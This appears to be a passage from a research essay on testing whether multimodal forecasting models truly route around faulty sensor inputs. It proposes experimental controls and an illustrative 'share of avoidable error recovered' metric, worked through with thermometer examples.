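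Removing the original filter raised PA-RNet's average error on health data from 0.962 to 1.057. This is some evidence that the filter helps, but the full model's error varied by more than that between levels of alteration. PA-RNet's settings include a "prior weight" of 0.5, which may refer to the same numerical column that TaTS uses. If so, half of each forecast doesn't depend on the text, and part of PA-RNet's advantage over a model without text may come from that column.

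### Controls that separate the explanations

The following controls would show much more than an error curve:

- **Swap one input's content** and measure how far the forecast moves before, during and after a fault. In a model that routes, the movement shrinks during the fault and recovers afterwards.
- **Cross clean and corrupted data over training and testing.** This gives four combinations, and reporting all of them would settle which one OmniField's noise test used.
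- **Give every model equal exposure to noise in training.** On one task, BioSync's apparent advantage disappeared when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues did this.
- **Include a model told which input is faulty.** Its error shows how much an ideal detector could help.
- **Test fault types that were not in training.** Windmann and colleagues keep their training faults separate from their test faults, and also reverse the direction of drift and spikes in an additional test.
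- **Test several faults with a common cause,** such as a power failure that affects many sensors.

Testing models from each training condition under every test condition is important because a model with fixed compromise weights can look like one that routes around a noisy sensor. In the earlier example, where thermometer A was noisy in half of the training data, the fixed-weight and adaptive models had similar errors when A was noisy at test time (3.01 and 2.77) and differed clearly only when A was healthy.

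Common-cause faults help to identify redundancy. If a power fault makes 50 of the town's 100 thermometers read 3 °C too high, the other 50 no longer dilute the fault enough to hide it, so the averaging model's forecast rises by 1.5 °C and its error rises from 4 to 6.25.

*SHAPE* (2022), which studies classification, points out that swapping one modality between examples changes how the modalities occur together. Pairing July temperatures with January humidity, for instance, could disrupt a model's forecasts just because that combination never appeared in its training data. Swapping between similar days would reduce this problem.

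*SHAPE* also shows that swaps between examples with the same answer and swaps between examples with different answers can have opposite effects, which can cancel in the average. Similarly, if a swap moves a forecast from 0.5 °C too low to 0.5 °C too high, the squared error doesn't change, even though the forecast has moved by 1 °C. Researchers should therefore record how far the forecast moves as well as its error.

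### How much avoidable error a model recovers

A model told which input is faulty also makes it possible to express robustness as a share of the avoidable error. The measure below and its example are illustrations made here, not an established standard:

share recovered = (fixed-weight error − model error) / (fixed-weight error − informed error).

A score of 0 means that the model does no better than fixed weights, and 1 means that it does as well as the informed model. With thermometer A noisy, the old fixed weights give an error of 5.92 and the best weights for a noisy A give 2.77. A model with an error of 4.00 scores

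(5.92 − 4.00) / (5.92 − 2.77) = 0.61.

That score doesn't prove that a model is routing. When A is noisy, a model that drops it has an error of 4.00, but so does a model that never uses A. They differ when A is healthy, with errors of 0.8 for the first model and 4 for the second. The fixed compromise learned from partly noisy data scores even higher, at 0.92, although its weights don't change when A becomes noisy.

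A fairer baseline would be a fixed-weight model with the same exposure to noise. Its error of 3.01 would replace 5.92 in the formula, and the model with an error of 4.00 would then score about −4. But the avoidable error would be only 0.24, so small measurement errors could change the score a lot. In the town with 100 thermometers, the averaging model already does as well as an informed one, so there is no avoidable error and the score is undefined.
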